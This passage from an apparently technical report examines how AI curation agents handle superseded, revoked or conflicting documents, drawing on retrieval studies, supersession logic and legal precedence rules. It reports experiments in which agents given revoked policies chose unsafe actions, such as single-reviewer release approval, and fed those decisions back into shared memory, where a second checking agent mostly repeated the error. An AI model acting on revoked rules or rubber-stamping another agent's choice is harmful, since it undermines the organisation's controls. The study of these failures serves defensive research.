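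*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested newer models on a problem closer to the one a curation agent faces. One experiment checked whether models can tell from the dates that a document no longer applies, using 50 real cases in which official sources had reversed an earlier rule or recommendation. Each model saw the same old document twice, once with a question dated when the document was still valid and once with a question dated after the reversal. A model that used the dates properly would give the old answer the first time and the new answer the second time.

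Given only the dates, Qwen2.5-72B made this switch in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the prompt also stated when the old evidence stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50. Llama switched in 47 when this information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Two smaller models improved much less.

The poor results with dates alone are partly excusable. A 2023 date doesn't show whether a policy is still in force, so a model with no information about a later change has little basis for deciding. But a curation agent has the same problem with most company documents, because the company's rules were probably not in its training data. It needs a stated end date or an explicit link to the replacement.

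Asking a model directly whether a document is out of date may not help either. In a separate test on 87 medical topics, Ahmed and colleagues gave models the dates of the source and the question, and asked them to label each recommendation as current, superseded or uncertain. A Llama model labelled every outdated recommendation as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. A curation agent that archived documents based on these labels would remove nearly half of the valid guidance.

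The newest model in these experiments is an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5. It answered 83 medical questions correctly without documents, but switched away from the correct answer on 74 of them when given a single outdated document. This figure may depend on the wording of the prompt. When Ahmed and colleagues told two smaller models to follow the document in case of conflict, the share of correct answers overturned rose from 30% to 66% for one and from 37% to 75% for the other. The experiment with the 50 reversals did not include GPT-5.5, so how well the newest models use dates is still unknown.

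Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking search results by a combination of relevance and date. Each set of results contained one current document and two outdated ones. With accurate dates, the share of correct answers that were overturned fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents up the list. The new logo on the finance policy could push it up a company's search results in the same way.

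### Recency compared with reliability

A newer document is often less reliable than the one it contradicts, so it matters whether a model responds to recency or reliability. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) examined responses to both in seven open-weight models. The models were small by current standards, with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). Each had to predict whether a risk score would be high or low one minute later, using a written summary and a series of numbers that pointed to opposite answers.

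In the recency setting, one source covered a later period than the other, and the later source was always right. In the reliability setting, both sources covered the same period but one was visibly damaged, and the undamaged source was always right. The damaged source either had half of its numbers missing or carried a note warning that the summary came from partly corrupted data. Across 2,000 cases in each setting, most models lost more accuracy in the reliability cases than in the recency ones. They also tended to give more weight to whichever source came last in the prompt.

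Carletti and colleagues never set the two cues against each other, so we can't predict from their results what a model would do when a recent but doubtful sales page contradicts an older, approved policy. Recency is also more useful in their task than it is for company rules. The risk to a machine or a patient changes from minute to minute, so the latest reading is usually the best guide to the next one. A 60-euro meal allowance, by contrast, is still valid after three years unless someone has changed it.

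Models do respond to some signs of reliability. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open-weight models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, although repeating the less credible claim could reverse the preference.

### Recent rumours and official policies

Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a test that closely resembles the allowance case. It has 60 invented company rules, on matters such as daily expense limits and parental leave, each in four successive versions with different values. For 18 of the rules, Xu added a recent chat message with a wrong value. The questions ask for a rule's current value, its value on a past date, or the current value of a rule that one of the chat messages misstates. A method scores a point if it ranks the correct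 document first.

Xu's proposed method, SmartVector, ranks documents by a weighted sum:

score = 0.35 × similarity + 0.25 × recency + 0.25 × confidence + 0.15 × links to other documents

The recency term halves every 30 days. Confidence starts at 0.90 for a policy, 0.75 for a wiki page and 0.30 for a chat message, and also halves every 30 days, with small adjustments for use and feedback. Xu compared this method with plain retrieval, which uses only similarity, and with versions that add only recency or only confidence.

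| Method | All questions | Current value | Value on a past date | Current value, with a rumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 31.2% | 50.0% | 1.7% | 61.9% |
| With recency | 66.7% | 60.0% | 71.7% | 71.4% |
| With confidence | 36.9% | 58.3% | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| SmartVector | 61.7% | 53.3% | 70.0% | 61.9% |

SmartVector was roughly twice as accurate overall as plain retrieval, but nearly all of the gain came from questions about past dates. It did no better than plain retrieval on the rumour questions.

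Adding recency alone gave the best result on the rumour questions, which is odd because a fresh rumour should mislead a method that favours new documents. This is probably because recency also lowered the ranking of the three outdated versions of each policy, which had been competing with the correct one. The advantage is small, since the percentages correspond to 15 correct answers out of 21, compared with 13 for plain retrieval and SmartVector. The total of 21 also doesn't match the 18 rumour questions that Xu describes.

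The confidence term protects official policies from rumours for only less than two months. A new policy starts with three times the confidence of a new chat message, but its confidence halves every 30 days, so it loses that lead after 30 × log₂ 3, or about 48 days. From then on, a new message has more confidence than the policy.

In the allowance case, the finance policy's score would have fallen to the minimum of 0.01 by March 2026, counting from its approval and ignoring use and feedback. The sales page, about two months old, would score roughly 0.19. The formula treats a rule that has been in force for three years as almost worthless. A longer half-life would reduce the problem, but rules don't lose their force gradually as news does. In Xu's own test, removing the confidence term raised SmartVector's overall accuracy from 61.7% to 66.7%.

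SmartVector also has a background process that settles contradictions by a majority vote among recency, source authority and user feedback. Xu argues that the three are rarely all wrong at once, but the vote gives the wrong answer if any two are wrong. For example, if sales staff rate their own newer page as helpful because they like its higher figure, recency and feedback outvote the finance policy's authority.

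The test used a basic word-matching search with no language model, and ran on artificial data with a single random seed. Xu acknowledges these limits and warns that in real collections people may dispute which version is correct.

### Successive versions of one document

The recency rule works best on successive versions of one document with a single owner. Version 4 of a travel policy comes from the same department as version 3, covers the same matter and has its own approval date, so all three premises are likely to hold. Tracking versions can also make answers much more accurate. Xu cites a test in which VersionRAG, a retrieval system by Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, correctly answered 90% of questions about versioned documents, compared with 58% for standard RAG.

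*GVD* (Sediqin, Thoppanahalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for maintaining such collections. The system treats two documents as versions of each other if at least three quarters of the rules in each have a close match in the other, then compares the rules one by one. The researchers ran it on 120 guideline documents from industrial clients, which formed 59 families of versions and required 4,396 decisions about individual rules.

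The system handled most of these without help, discarding 2,719 duplicates and adding 1,173 new rules. Its policy is to send contradictions and refinements to a person. It found 187 contradictions and 194 refinements, together about 9% of the decisions. A person also reviews any rule in which a value has changed or a requirement has turned into its opposite.

Sediqin and colleagues therefore don't automatically prefer the newest version, even within a family of versions. Their caution is sensible for an agent that edits. A new version can contain a typing error, such as 600 euros for 60, and someone may upload an old version again by mistake, making it look like the newest. If the agent has already changed every other page to 600, correcting the new version won't fix those pages.

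Recency can still break a tie between unrelated documents. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for the policies that govern a company's AI systems, compares conflicting policies by assigned priority, then by effect (a ban overrides a permission), and then by specificity. It compares their versions only if they tie on all three.

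## Establishing that one document has replaced another

To establish that one document has superseded another, a curation agent has to confirm that the replacement has a later date, that it is of a kind that can replace the older document, that their scopes overlap, and that its issuer had the right to make the change. If finance approves a new travel policy in April 2026, that policy meets all of these conditions. The sales wiki page of January 2026 is later than the current policy and covers some of the same trips, but a wiki page cannot replace a policy, and the sales team has no right to change this one.

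Once the agent has established that one document replaced the other, the two no longer contradict each other, because they cover different periods. The old allowance applies until the day before the new one takes effect.

### Replacement, amendment, expiry and withdrawal

A rule can stop applying in several ways, and some of them leave no successor.

| Change | What happens | Example | What applies afterwards |
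|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | A new document takes over everything the old one covered | Finance approves a new travel policy | The new policy |
| Partial amendment | A new document changes some provisions | A finance circular raises the meal allowance to 75 euros | The circular, plus the rest of the old policy |
| Expiry | The rule ends on a date set in advance | An 80-euro rate for a trade fair lapses on 30 June | The general rate |
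| Withdrawal | The issuer cancels the rule and puts nothing in its place | Finance cancels the Swiss addendum | Probably the general rate, if finance meant it to cover Switzerland |

The agent has to record a partial amendment against the individual provision it changes. If a circular amends one provision of a travel policy and the agent marks the whole policy as replaced, readers lose the rules on hotels and rail travel, which the circular did not change.

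A document that expires on 30 June looks the same on 1 July, so the agent needs the end date in a form it can check. Withdrawing a document requires a notice, because if finance simply deletes the Swiss addendum, any page that copied the 90-euro figure will still look current and the agent will have nothing to compare it with.

When an issuer withdraws a replacement, the older rule doesn't necessarily come back into force. Under the UK's Interpretation Act 1978, if Parliament repeals an act that repealed an earlier one, the earlier act stays repealed unless Parliament provides otherwise. Few companies are likely to have a rule on this, so an agent shouldn't restore an old policy just because the company has withdrawn its replacement.

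### The authority closure and the active frontier

Bacellar (2026), in *Controlling Authority Retrieval*, a single-author preprint from April, defines supersession precisely enough for software to use. Every document has a time, a scope and a text. Document *d′* supersedes document *d*, written *d* ⇝ *d′*, when three conditions hold:

1. The two document types form a pair on an agreed list. For example, a patch release can supersede the disclosure of a vulnerability.
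2. *d′* is later than *d*.
3. The pair passes a scope test, which requires at least some overlap.

If a second version supersedes the first and a third supersedes the second, the third also supersedes the first.

This definition identifies the issuer only through the document type, which works for court rulings because only a court can issue one. In a company, anyone can save a file called "Travel policy", so an agent would need a separate check on who approved it. "Later" in the second condition should refer to the effective date because, as Bacellar points out, a replacing document can be published before the document it replaces but take effect after it.

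The definition leads to two sets. Let *A* be the documents that an ordinary search returns. The authority closure adds every document that supersedes one of them:

cl(*A*) = *A* ∪ {*d′* : *d* ⇝ *d′* for some *d* in *A*}

The active frontier of a set *S* keeps only the documents that nothing else in the set supersedes:

front(*S*) = {*d* in *S* : there is no *d′* in *S* with *d* ⇝ *d′*}

Ordinary search stops at *A*. Bacellar argues that it should return front(cl(*A*)).

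Suppose finance approves new versions of its policy in April 2026 and January 2027, each fully replacing the one before.

| Label | Document | Allowance | What supersedes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Finance policy, March 2023 | 60 euros | P2 and P3 |
| P2 | Finance policy, April 2026 | 75 | P3 |
| P3 | Finance policy, January 2027 | 80 | Nothing |
| S | Swiss addendum, June 2024 | 90 | Nothing |
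| W | Sales wiki page, January 2026 | 75 | Nothing |

In February 2027 an employee in Lyon asks about the meal allowance, and the search returns P1 and W. So *A* = {P1, W}.

The closure includes P2 and P3 because both supersede P1. Nothing supersedes W, and S is excluded because it supersedes neither P1 nor W. So cl(*A*) = {P1, P2, P3, W}.

The frontier excludes P1, which P2 and P3 supersede, and P2, which P3 supersedes. This leaves front(cl(*A*)) = {P3, W}.

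The search had found only outdated figures, and the procedure recovered the current figure of 80 euros. But it also kept the wiki page, which lists 75 euros, because no rule lets a policy supersede a wiki page. The frontier removes documents that others have replaced and leaves all other contradictions unresolved. The procedure also never fetches the Swiss addendum, which an employee in Zurich would need, because an exception doesn't supersede the general rule.

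Two of the changes in the earlier table, partial replacement and expiry, fit this account badly. If P2 were a circular about meals only, and the list let a circular supersede a policy, P1 would drop out of the frontier along with its hotel rules. A company could avoid this by treating each provision as a separate document. An expired rule with no successor would stay in the frontier indefinitely. Withdrawal fits better if the issuer publishes a notice, which can count as the superseding document.

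Bacellar also proves a limit on systems that use only scopes and dates. Suppose a company files its rules on meals, hotels, rail travel and mileage under one scope, "travel", and each has its own equally long chain of versions. In the worst case, a program using only this information picks the right chain one time in four. If the search finds the old document 90% of the time, at most 22.5% of results are correct (0.9 × 1/4). The program also needs the rules about which documents supersede which.

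An experiment on invented records of staff share trading supports the same conclusion. Some records concerned the same employee and share as the question but were unrelated to it. On the hardest questions, choosing later records by date was correct 65.2% of the time, and adding rules about record types raised this to 77.6%.

### Why search misses the replacing document

People usually ask about a rule using the words of the document they already know. In Bacellar's main example, an engineer asks whether a vulnerability called prototype pollution in lodash, a JavaScript library, is still unpatched. The original disclosure matches almost every word of the question. The release note for the patch describes a release and a fix in version 4.17.12, and a search by similarity of meaning ranked it 420th out of about 2,300 documents. A finance circular called "Revised subsistence rates" could also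 rank low when an employee asks how much they can claim for dinner.

Larger search models did not solve this. In one model family, the share of questions for which the patch note appeared in the top five results fell from 26.4% to 21.4% as the models grew from 33 million to 335 million parameters.

Bacellar's alternative first searches for the old document, which does share the question's vocabulary. It then looks up that document's identifier in an index that links old documents to their replacements. The table shows the proportion of questions for which the replacement appeared in the top five results.

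| Collection | Pairs of documents | Keyword search | Similarity search | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security advisories and patch notes | 159 | 13.8% | 27.0% | 97.5% |
| US Supreme Court rulings and the rulings that overruled them | 122 | 89.3% | 17.2% | 92.6% |
| Drug labels and recall notices | 500 | 0.4% | 6.4% | 77.4% |

Keyword search did well on the court rulings because courts name the cases they overrule, and the gap between 89.3% and 92.6% is within the margin of error. Companies could do the same with little effort by including in each new policy the title and version of the one it replaces. This would make the new policy easier to find and give a curation agent explicit evidence that the old one has been replaced.

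The drug result is less convincing. The questions described a medical condition without naming the drug, so the search sometimes found a different drug for the same condition. The test also treats a recall notice as replacing the drug's approved label. But recalls usually concern particular batches, and a recalled drug may well keep its approval, so a recall notice that overlaps with the label in scope hasn't necessarily replaced it.

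The two-stage scores also depend on links that someone had already recorded. Each disclosure was paired with its patch note using an advisory that pointed to the release. No program could have matched them by vulnerability identifier, because none of the 159 patch notes contains the identifier of the vulnerability it fixes. Whenever the search found the old disclosure, the index supplied the right patch note, so the 97.5% is the rate at which keyword search found the disclosure. Bacellar says that the theory assumes a known supersession relation. The results are good evidence for recording replacements, but they don't help an agent work out whether a replacement took place.

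Bacellar also tested how the search method affected answers. GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small language model, had to say whether each of the 159 vulnerabilities had a patch, and all of them did. The model wrongly claimed that there was no patch in 39.0% of cases with similarity search and 16.4% with the two-stage search. Such an error could lead an engineer to put off an available fix. The two-stage search supplied the patch note in 97.5% of cases, so most of the remaining errors occurred even though the model had the note. A newer model would probably make fewer of them.

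### Whether marking a document as replaced is enough

Bacellar's test of correct retrieval allows a replaced document in the results if a replacement is also there, but the preprint recommends filtering out the replaced document before a model answers. *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, a September 2026 study of five memory systems for AI agents, shows why this filtering matters.

The researchers loaded each system with a revoked policy and its replacement, then asked it an ordinary question and passed the results to a language model. The model had to choose between a safe action and an unsafe one that only the revoked policy allowed. One of the nine scenarios involved a revoked rule that let a single reviewer approve a software release. Nine models tried each scenario ten times.

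In the main test, the revoked policy was already marked as revoked in the store. Graphiti still returned it with its normal settings, and mem0 did so once the researchers had switched off its default filter. Both systems ranked the revoked policy above its replacement in every scenario. The models received only the text, without the mark or the dates, and chose the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 runs (43.1%).

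| Safeguard | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Instruction to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Check on the chosen action, with the revoked text supplied | 18.1% |
| Removing marked records before the model reads them | 0% |

The instruction helped little because nothing in the text showed which policy was superseded. A company wiki could fail in the same way. If an agent puts a "superseded" banner at the top of a page and a RAG system retrieves only a passage from the middle, the model that answers never receives the banner.

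The abstract's claim that no system enforces revocation by default is too strong for records that are already marked. mem0 withheld these records when its normal filter was on, and cognee and langmem had kept no old records to return. The nine scenarios are also invented, and results varied widely between them. The unsafe choice was much more common where the prompt contained no rule against it (81.0%) than where it contained one (12.9%), though the two figures come from different scenarios.

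Filtering stops working once somebody has copied the old rule. In a follow-up on Graphiti, an agent that had acted on a revoked policy wrote its decision into the store as a new record, which passed the filter because it had no revocation mark. The next agent chose the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs, and two steps later the figure was 83.1%. When the decisions went through Graphiti's normal intake, which discarded most of them, the figures were 7.5% and 12.8%. So a curation agent that marks a policy as replaced also has to look for pages that repeat it.

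Checking with a second agent gave little protection. The second agent, with a differently worded question, received the same revoked policy and chose the unsafe action in 96.3% of the runs where the first agent had done so.

In *ContextNest*, Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a search index excludes old versions of documents. They wrote outdated versions of six documents, each contradicting the current version on five facts, and asked one question about each of the 30 facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered and Claude Opus 4.7 marked the answers.

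| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Current documents selected by tag | 29 of 30 |
| Keyword search over current and old versions | 28 of 30 |
| Keyword search over current versions only | 27 of 30 |

Excluding the old versions made keyword search worse by one question, which is too small a difference to mean anything. With the old versions included, the model gave one outdated answer, about the format of error messages. Its other mistake was unrelated to versions and happened because the search missed the right document.

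Sulpovar and colleagues present their experiment as a demonstration of how retrieval can fail and warn against reading much into the scores. Sulpovar's company also makes the software. The experiment gives little support for excluding old versions, so the main evidence for this comes from the revoked-records study.

### Keeping old versions for questions about the past

An agent can remove a replaced document from everyday search but should not delete it. Late expense claims still depend on the old reimbursement rate, and an auditor may ask which rule applied when finance approved a claim two years ago.

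*VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) describes a system for answering questions about documents that have several versions. The system stores each version separately, links the versions in order, and records what changed from each one to the next. It answers questions about a particular version by searching only that version, and questions about changes by searching the recorded changes.

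The 90% score mentioned earlier comes from 100 questions about 34 files of software documentation. The advantage over ordinary RAG was largest on questions that depend on versions:

| Type of question | Number | VersionRAG | Ordinary RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a particular version contains | 20 | 100% | 55% |
| Which versions exist | 20 | 100% | 35% |
| All questions about changes | 20 | 70% | 25% |

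Ten of the twenty questions about changes asked about changes that no changelog recorded, such as the version in which a function disappeared. VersionRAG answered six of these ten correctly, while ordinary RAG and a more elaborate competitor each answered at most one. The sample is small, and these results come from the best of three language models. With the weakest model, VersionRAG's overall score fell to 55%, compared with 47% for ordinary RAG.

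The system also relies on each document having version information in its first pages and a similar structure from one version to the next. Software manuals usually have both, but many wiki pages have neither. If the system misinterprets a change, the error stays in its records until someone corrects it or rebuilds the index.

ContextNest offers a simpler way to keep old versions available. A normal link leads to the latest published version, while a link with a checkpoint number leads to the version that was current when the system recorded that checkpoint. A company can therefore hide old rules from everyday searches and still reproduce what an agent would have read at the time. But the checkpoint reflects when someone published a rule, so the company must separately record when the rule took effect.

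### When replacement is only implied

All of these methods work best when someone has recorded that one document replaces another. Nobody has done so in the meal allowance case. Under Bacellar's definition, the policy, the director's message and the sales page have no supersession relation, so the frontier contains all three and the agent still has to resolve the contradiction.

Software is unreliable at inferring from text that one document has replaced another. In a second version of the revoked-records test, the memory systems received plain text in which only the wording indicated that a new policy replaced an old one. Zep recorded the revocation in six of the nine scenarios and Graphiti in four. The other three systems recorded none and kept both policies as current.

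The researchers' own safeguard compares the texts that a search returns and withholds the older of two conflicting ones. With mem0, it prevented every unsafe action in this version of the test, but in one configuration it also withheld 8 of 25 current records. An earlier design treated the higher-ranked record as newer when it had no dates. On one store, this led it to withhold the current policy and keep the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The final design keeps both records and reports a conflict when it can't determine which is older.

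The finance director's message doesn't establish that the policy has been replaced either, because it reads as a plan and its scope is unclear. Bacellar suggests giving an uncertain link a probability, but leaves open how to learn that probability from text. If the agent puts the chance that the increase took effect at 60%, that is a good reason to show the message to someone in finance who is looking at the policy, but not to hide the policy, which would still have a 40% chance of being in force.

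The agent can search for an approval, link the message to the policy as a possible replacement, and draft the amendment that finance would need to approve. ContextNest's governed mode would suit that draft, because it hides a new version from other agents until a reviewer other than its author approves it. A company would have to switch this mode on, since the default mode approves new documents automatically. Until finance replies, the policy should keep its status and its figure of 60 euros.

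If finance confirms that it approved the increase from 1 January, the sales page was correct, and the agent can record 31 December 2025 as the last day of the 60-euro rate and keep the old text for claims about earlier trips. If finance never approved the increase, the policy still applies, and the sales page needs correcting even though it has the later date.

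## Ranking documents by authority

When nothing in the files shows that one document has replaced another, a curation agent can still follow the one that ranks higher in an authority hierarchy. This is more stable than the recency rule, because the sales team could edit its wiki page every morning without changing which document the agent follows. But the choice of document depends on what the ranking measures, and a company could reasonably define authority in several ways.

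### Issuer, type and approval

A ranking by issuer puts the board's documents above a department's, and a department's above a team's. A ranking by document type puts any policy above any wiki page, whoever wrote them. A ranking by approval puts a formally approved document above a draft or an unreviewed note. These rankings usually give the same order, because senior people approve policies and almost anyone can edit a wiki, but they give different orders in the allowance case.

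| Document | Rank by issuer | Rank by type | Rank by approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director's message (75 euros) | 1 | 3 | 2 (none recorded) |
| Finance policy (60 euros) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sales wiki page (75 euros) | 3 | 2 | 2 (none recorded) |

An agent that ranks documents by type or approval chooses 60 euros, while one that ranks them by issuer chooses 75 euros if it treats the director's message as a decision. A draft of a new travel policy would be harder to rank, because it has the right type and issuer but no approval.

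Many organisations rank document types in roughly this order:

| Type | What it contains | Travel example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | What the organisation requires and who is responsible | Staff may claim for meals when they travel |
| Standard | Precise requirements that put the policy into effect | The limit is 60 euros a day |
| Procedure | The steps to follow | Submit the form within 30 days |
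| Guideline | Advice that staff may depart from | Book a hotel that includes breakfast |
| Wiki | Whatever staff find useful to write down | Which restaurants near the Lyon office give proper receipts |

Companies use these labels loosely, so an agent that goes by title alone will rank some documents wrongly. A department may call a binding document a "guideline" or call a page of unapproved advice a "policy". The finance policy in the allowance case also contains a figure that would be better placed in a standard.

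### When the legal maxims collide

The legal maxim *lex superior derogat legi inferiori* means that a higher law overrides a lower one. A constitution prevails over a statute, and a statute prevails over a regulation that a minister makes under it. The minister's power comes from the legislature, so the minister can't use it to overrule the legislature. Another maxim, *lex specialis derogat legi generali*, means that a specific rule overrides a general one, on the assumption that whoever wrote the specific rule had that situation in mind.

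Either maxim can conflict with *lex posterior*, the rule that later laws prevail. The 2027 policy imagined earlier sets a rate of 65 euros and doesn't mention the Swiss addendum, so an employee in Zurich gets 65 euros if the later document prevails and 90 if the more specific one does. Courts usually presume that a later general law leaves an earlier special one in place unless the legislature clearly meant to replace it. That presumption suits this case, but it would be much weaker if the new policy contained the line "these rates apply to every office".

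A higher-ranking document can also conflict with a more specific one. Suppose company policy caps hotel bills at 150 euros a night, while the London office's guide allows 220. The guide fits London prices better, but the office can't raise the cap unless it has the authority to. An agent should therefore check whether the higher-ranking document permits local exceptions before it compares the figures.

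Rank and specificity will often conflict, because companies usually rank broad policies above detailed local pages. An agent that always follows the higher-ranked document will erase useful local rules, but if it always follows the more specific one, any team can escape a policy by writing something narrower.

One remedy is to apply the tests in a fixed order. *A Unified Policy Architecture* compares priority first, then specificity, then version. Under that order, the company policy overrides the London guide if the policy has the higher priority. The Swiss addendum takes precedence over the 2027 policy as long as the two have equal priority, because specificity is compared before version.

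### A ranking agreed in advance

US federal contracts use a hierarchy under unusually good conditions. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs how federal agencies buy goods and services, and its clause *52.215-8 Order of Precedence-Uniform Contract Format* (1997) fixes what happens when parts of a contract disagree. Precedence runs in this order:

1. The Schedule, excluding the specifications
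2. Representations and other instructions
3. Contract clauses
4. Other documents, exhibits and attachments
5. The specifications

The Schedule contains the commercial terms, such as quantities, prices and delivery dates. If it requires 500 pumps by June and an attached project plan gives July, June applies, even if the plan is newer. The clause ranks each statement by its place in the contract, regardless of its date or author.

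A ranking works in a contract because the number of documents is limited, each has a known place, and both sides accept the order before any dispute arises. It also helps that the lower-ranked text stays in place and the parts of it that don't conflict still apply. A curation agent could likewise use the hierarchy only to decide which statement to follow, leaving the other document intact.

The clause doesn't settle contradictions between two attachments, because they have the same rank. Somebody also has to establish that there is an inconsistency before the clause applies, which raises the same questions of scope and wording as the meal allowance.

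Even this hierarchy has more than one version. The October 1997 text was still in the official regulation in March 2026. But the Department of Homeland Security has required its staff to use revised model text instead since 3 November 2025, under a memorandum from its chief procurement officer (Courtney, 2025, *FAR Class Deviation (Number 26-08) for FAR Part 15*). Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15*, gave the same instruction at the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies. Both documents list the order-of-precedence clause among those updated for clarity, for cross-references or to remove outdated content. Contracting officers may decide whether to amend the terms of contracts already awarded.

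The law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) that the regulation's governing council proposed permanent rules for this part and its clauses on 18 September 2026, and that the proposals so far go further than the interim text. Wiley's guide *FAR and DFARS Overhaul* notes that many agencies have already issued contracts on the interim terms. An agent that handles federal contracts therefore has to apply the order of precedence in each contract, even if the clause has a newer version.

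A company could write a similar clause into the policy that governs its other policies. The clause would need a default rank for unlisted documents, because staff keep creating new ones.

### Preferred subtheories

In 1989 the AI researcher Gerhard Brewka proposed a formal way to reason from ranked statements that contradict each other. It selects what he called preferred subtheories. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) gives the definition. Let Γ be all the statements, divided into levels Γ₁ (the highest) to Γₙ. A preferred subtheory is a set Σ = Σ₁ ∪ … ∪ Σₙ such that, for every level *i*,

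Σ₁ ∪ … ∪ Σᵢ is a maximal consistent subset of Γ₁ ∪ … ∪ Γᵢ.

"Consistent" means that all the statements can be true together. "Maximal" means that adding any other statement from those levels would create a contradiction. *Argumentative inference in uncertain and inconsistent knowledge bases* (2013) describes this as a procedure that keeps as many statements from the top level as can be true together, then adds as many as possible from the next level, and so on down.

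The allowance documents provide four statements about March 2026:

- **P** (finance policy): the rate for the Lyon trip is 60 euros.
- **S** (Swiss addendum): the rate for staff in Switzerland is 90 euros.
- **M** (director's message, read as a decision): the rate for the Lyon trip is 75 euros.
- **W** (sales wiki page): the rate for the Lyon trip is 75 euros.

The agent also needs the rule that one trip has only one rate. Without that rule, none of these statements would conflict. The table shows the procedure applied under two rankings.

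| Step | Ranked by document type | Ranked by issuer |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Keep P and S | Keep M |
| Level 2 | Drop W, which contradicts P | Keep S; drop P, which contradicts M |
| Level 3 | Drop M, which contradicts P | Keep W, which agrees with M |
| Result | {P, S}: 60 euros for Lyon | {M, S, W}: 75 euros for Lyon |

The logic is the same in both columns, so any difference in the employee's allowance comes from the ranking. The reading of the director's message also matters, because if "we are moving to 75" only describes a plan, it doesn't contradict the policy. The ranking by issuer then keeps the message, the policy and the addendum, drops the sales page, and gives 60 euros.

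If the company gives the policy and the sales page equal rank, with the message below them, the procedure returns two preferred subtheories, {P, S} and {W, S, M}. This is sensible, because it shows that the ranking doesn't decide the matter. But *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (2024), which describes a related method for sources of unequal reliability, warns that the number of possible sets of beliefs can grow exponentially with the number of contradictions. Each independent tie between two statements doubles that number, so 20 such ties produce 1,048,576 possible versions of the company's rules.

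The result also depends on how the agent states each rule. Suppose it writes the policy as one universal rule, "every trip earns 60 euros", and ranks the more specific Swiss addendum above it. A single trip by someone in Zurich contradicts the universal rule, so the procedure drops the entire policy, and the employee in Lyon is left without an allowance. *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* suggests treating a general rule as separate statements, one for each case. The agent then drops only the Swiss cases and keeps the rest of the policy.

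Putting company rules into ordinary logic creates a further problem, because every "if" statement also works backwards. The paper's example is the rule that someone who owns a driving licence may drive a car. Read backwards, it implies that anyone who may not drive has no licence, which is false of a licensed driver who has been drinking. Similarly, an agent that knows "travelling staff get 60 euros" and finds a claim paid at 75 could conclude that the employee wasn't travelling.

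To avoid this, researchers have built other logics with default rules that hold unless an exception applies. *Complexity of Prioritized Default Logics* (2011) explains how priorities in these systems can implement *lex specialis*. For example, when a program reasons about male priests, information about priests overrides information about men in general. The paper compares two such systems, one by Brewka and one by Baader and Hollunder, which can produce different conclusions from the same rules and priorities. So a company that has agreed on its ranking may still have to choose how its agent applies it.

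### Should a policy always beat a wiki page?

The simplest hierarchy for a company ranks policies above wiki pages. It works for most pairs of documents but fails in at least four kinds of case.

Under a security policy from 2021, staff must report a lost laptop by calling a number that the company has since disconnected. The IT team's wiki page has the current number. An agent that "corrects" the wiki to match the policy leaves staff with no way to report a theft. The owner of the policy can decide that staff must phone, but can't decide that a dead number works. Authority settles what the rule is, whereas facts and descriptions of practice need checking against the world. (The dead number also suggests that nobody is looking after the policy.)

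An approved exception may be documented only on a wiki. Suppose the travel policy requires staff to book flights through an agency, but finance has agreed in a support ticket that research staff may book their own, because the agency can't arrange trips to remote field sites. Only the research team's wiki page mentions this. An agent that ranks documents by type will put the policy above the page and remove the only place where a researcher would find the exception. If the agent ranks by approval instead, the exception has the same authority as the policy, because finance decided both.

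The agent should therefore rank the page by the authority of the decision it records. It can follow the link to the ticket and confirm who approved the exception, for whom and until when. If the page has no link and says only that "finance is fine with this", the agent can follow up the claim but should not treat it as approval.

Two policies of equal rank can also conflict. For example, human resources might require managers to delete interview notes after six months, while the legal department requires them to keep all recruitment records for two years. Comparing dates doesn't help, because neither department can repeal the other's rule. Following the more specific policy would favour deletion, since interview notes are one kind of recruitment record, but deleting them could be a serious mistake if the legal department's rule reflects a statute.

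Sometimes staff can satisfy two conflicting policies by obeying the stricter one, such as when one allows personal phones in a laboratory and the other bans them. That doesn't work for the interview notes after six months, because one policy requires keeping them and the other requires deleting them, so someone with authority over both departments has to decide. Until then, keeping the notes is the easier mistake to reverse, although keeping them for long may breach privacy rules.

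Finally, a department can issue a policy on something it has no right to decide. Suppose marketing publishes a policy that lets its managers sign contracts worth up to 20,000 euros, but only finance can grant signing powers, and it has set the limit at 5,000. Marketing's document uses the official template and has the approval of the head of marketing, so it ranks highly by type and by approval. A purchasing assistant's wiki page that repeats the 5,000 limit would rank lower, even though it gives the correct limit.

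Finance outranks human resources on expenses but not on parental leave, so the agent can't rely on a single list of issuers ranked by seniority. It needs a register of who owns each subject. Without one, it can't detect that a policy falls outside its issuer's remit.

A narrower version of the claim holds in all four cases, but applying it takes more work than checking a title for the word "policy". A policy should take precedence over a wiki page when both state a rule, the policy is in force, its issuer had the right to decide the matter, and the page doesn't record a decision by someone with the same right.

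### Why copies don't add support

An agent that counts documents as well as ranking them may count the same source twice. Two of the allowance documents give 75 euros for Lyon and only one gives 60, but the sales team probably took its figure from the director's message. If so, those two documents amount to one source.

Suppose only the two figures are possible and equally likely at the start, and anyone who looks up the allowance writes down the right one 80% of the time. One page then favours its figure by 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. If three people independently looked it up and found the same figure, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If one person looked it up and two others copied the page, the odds remain 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

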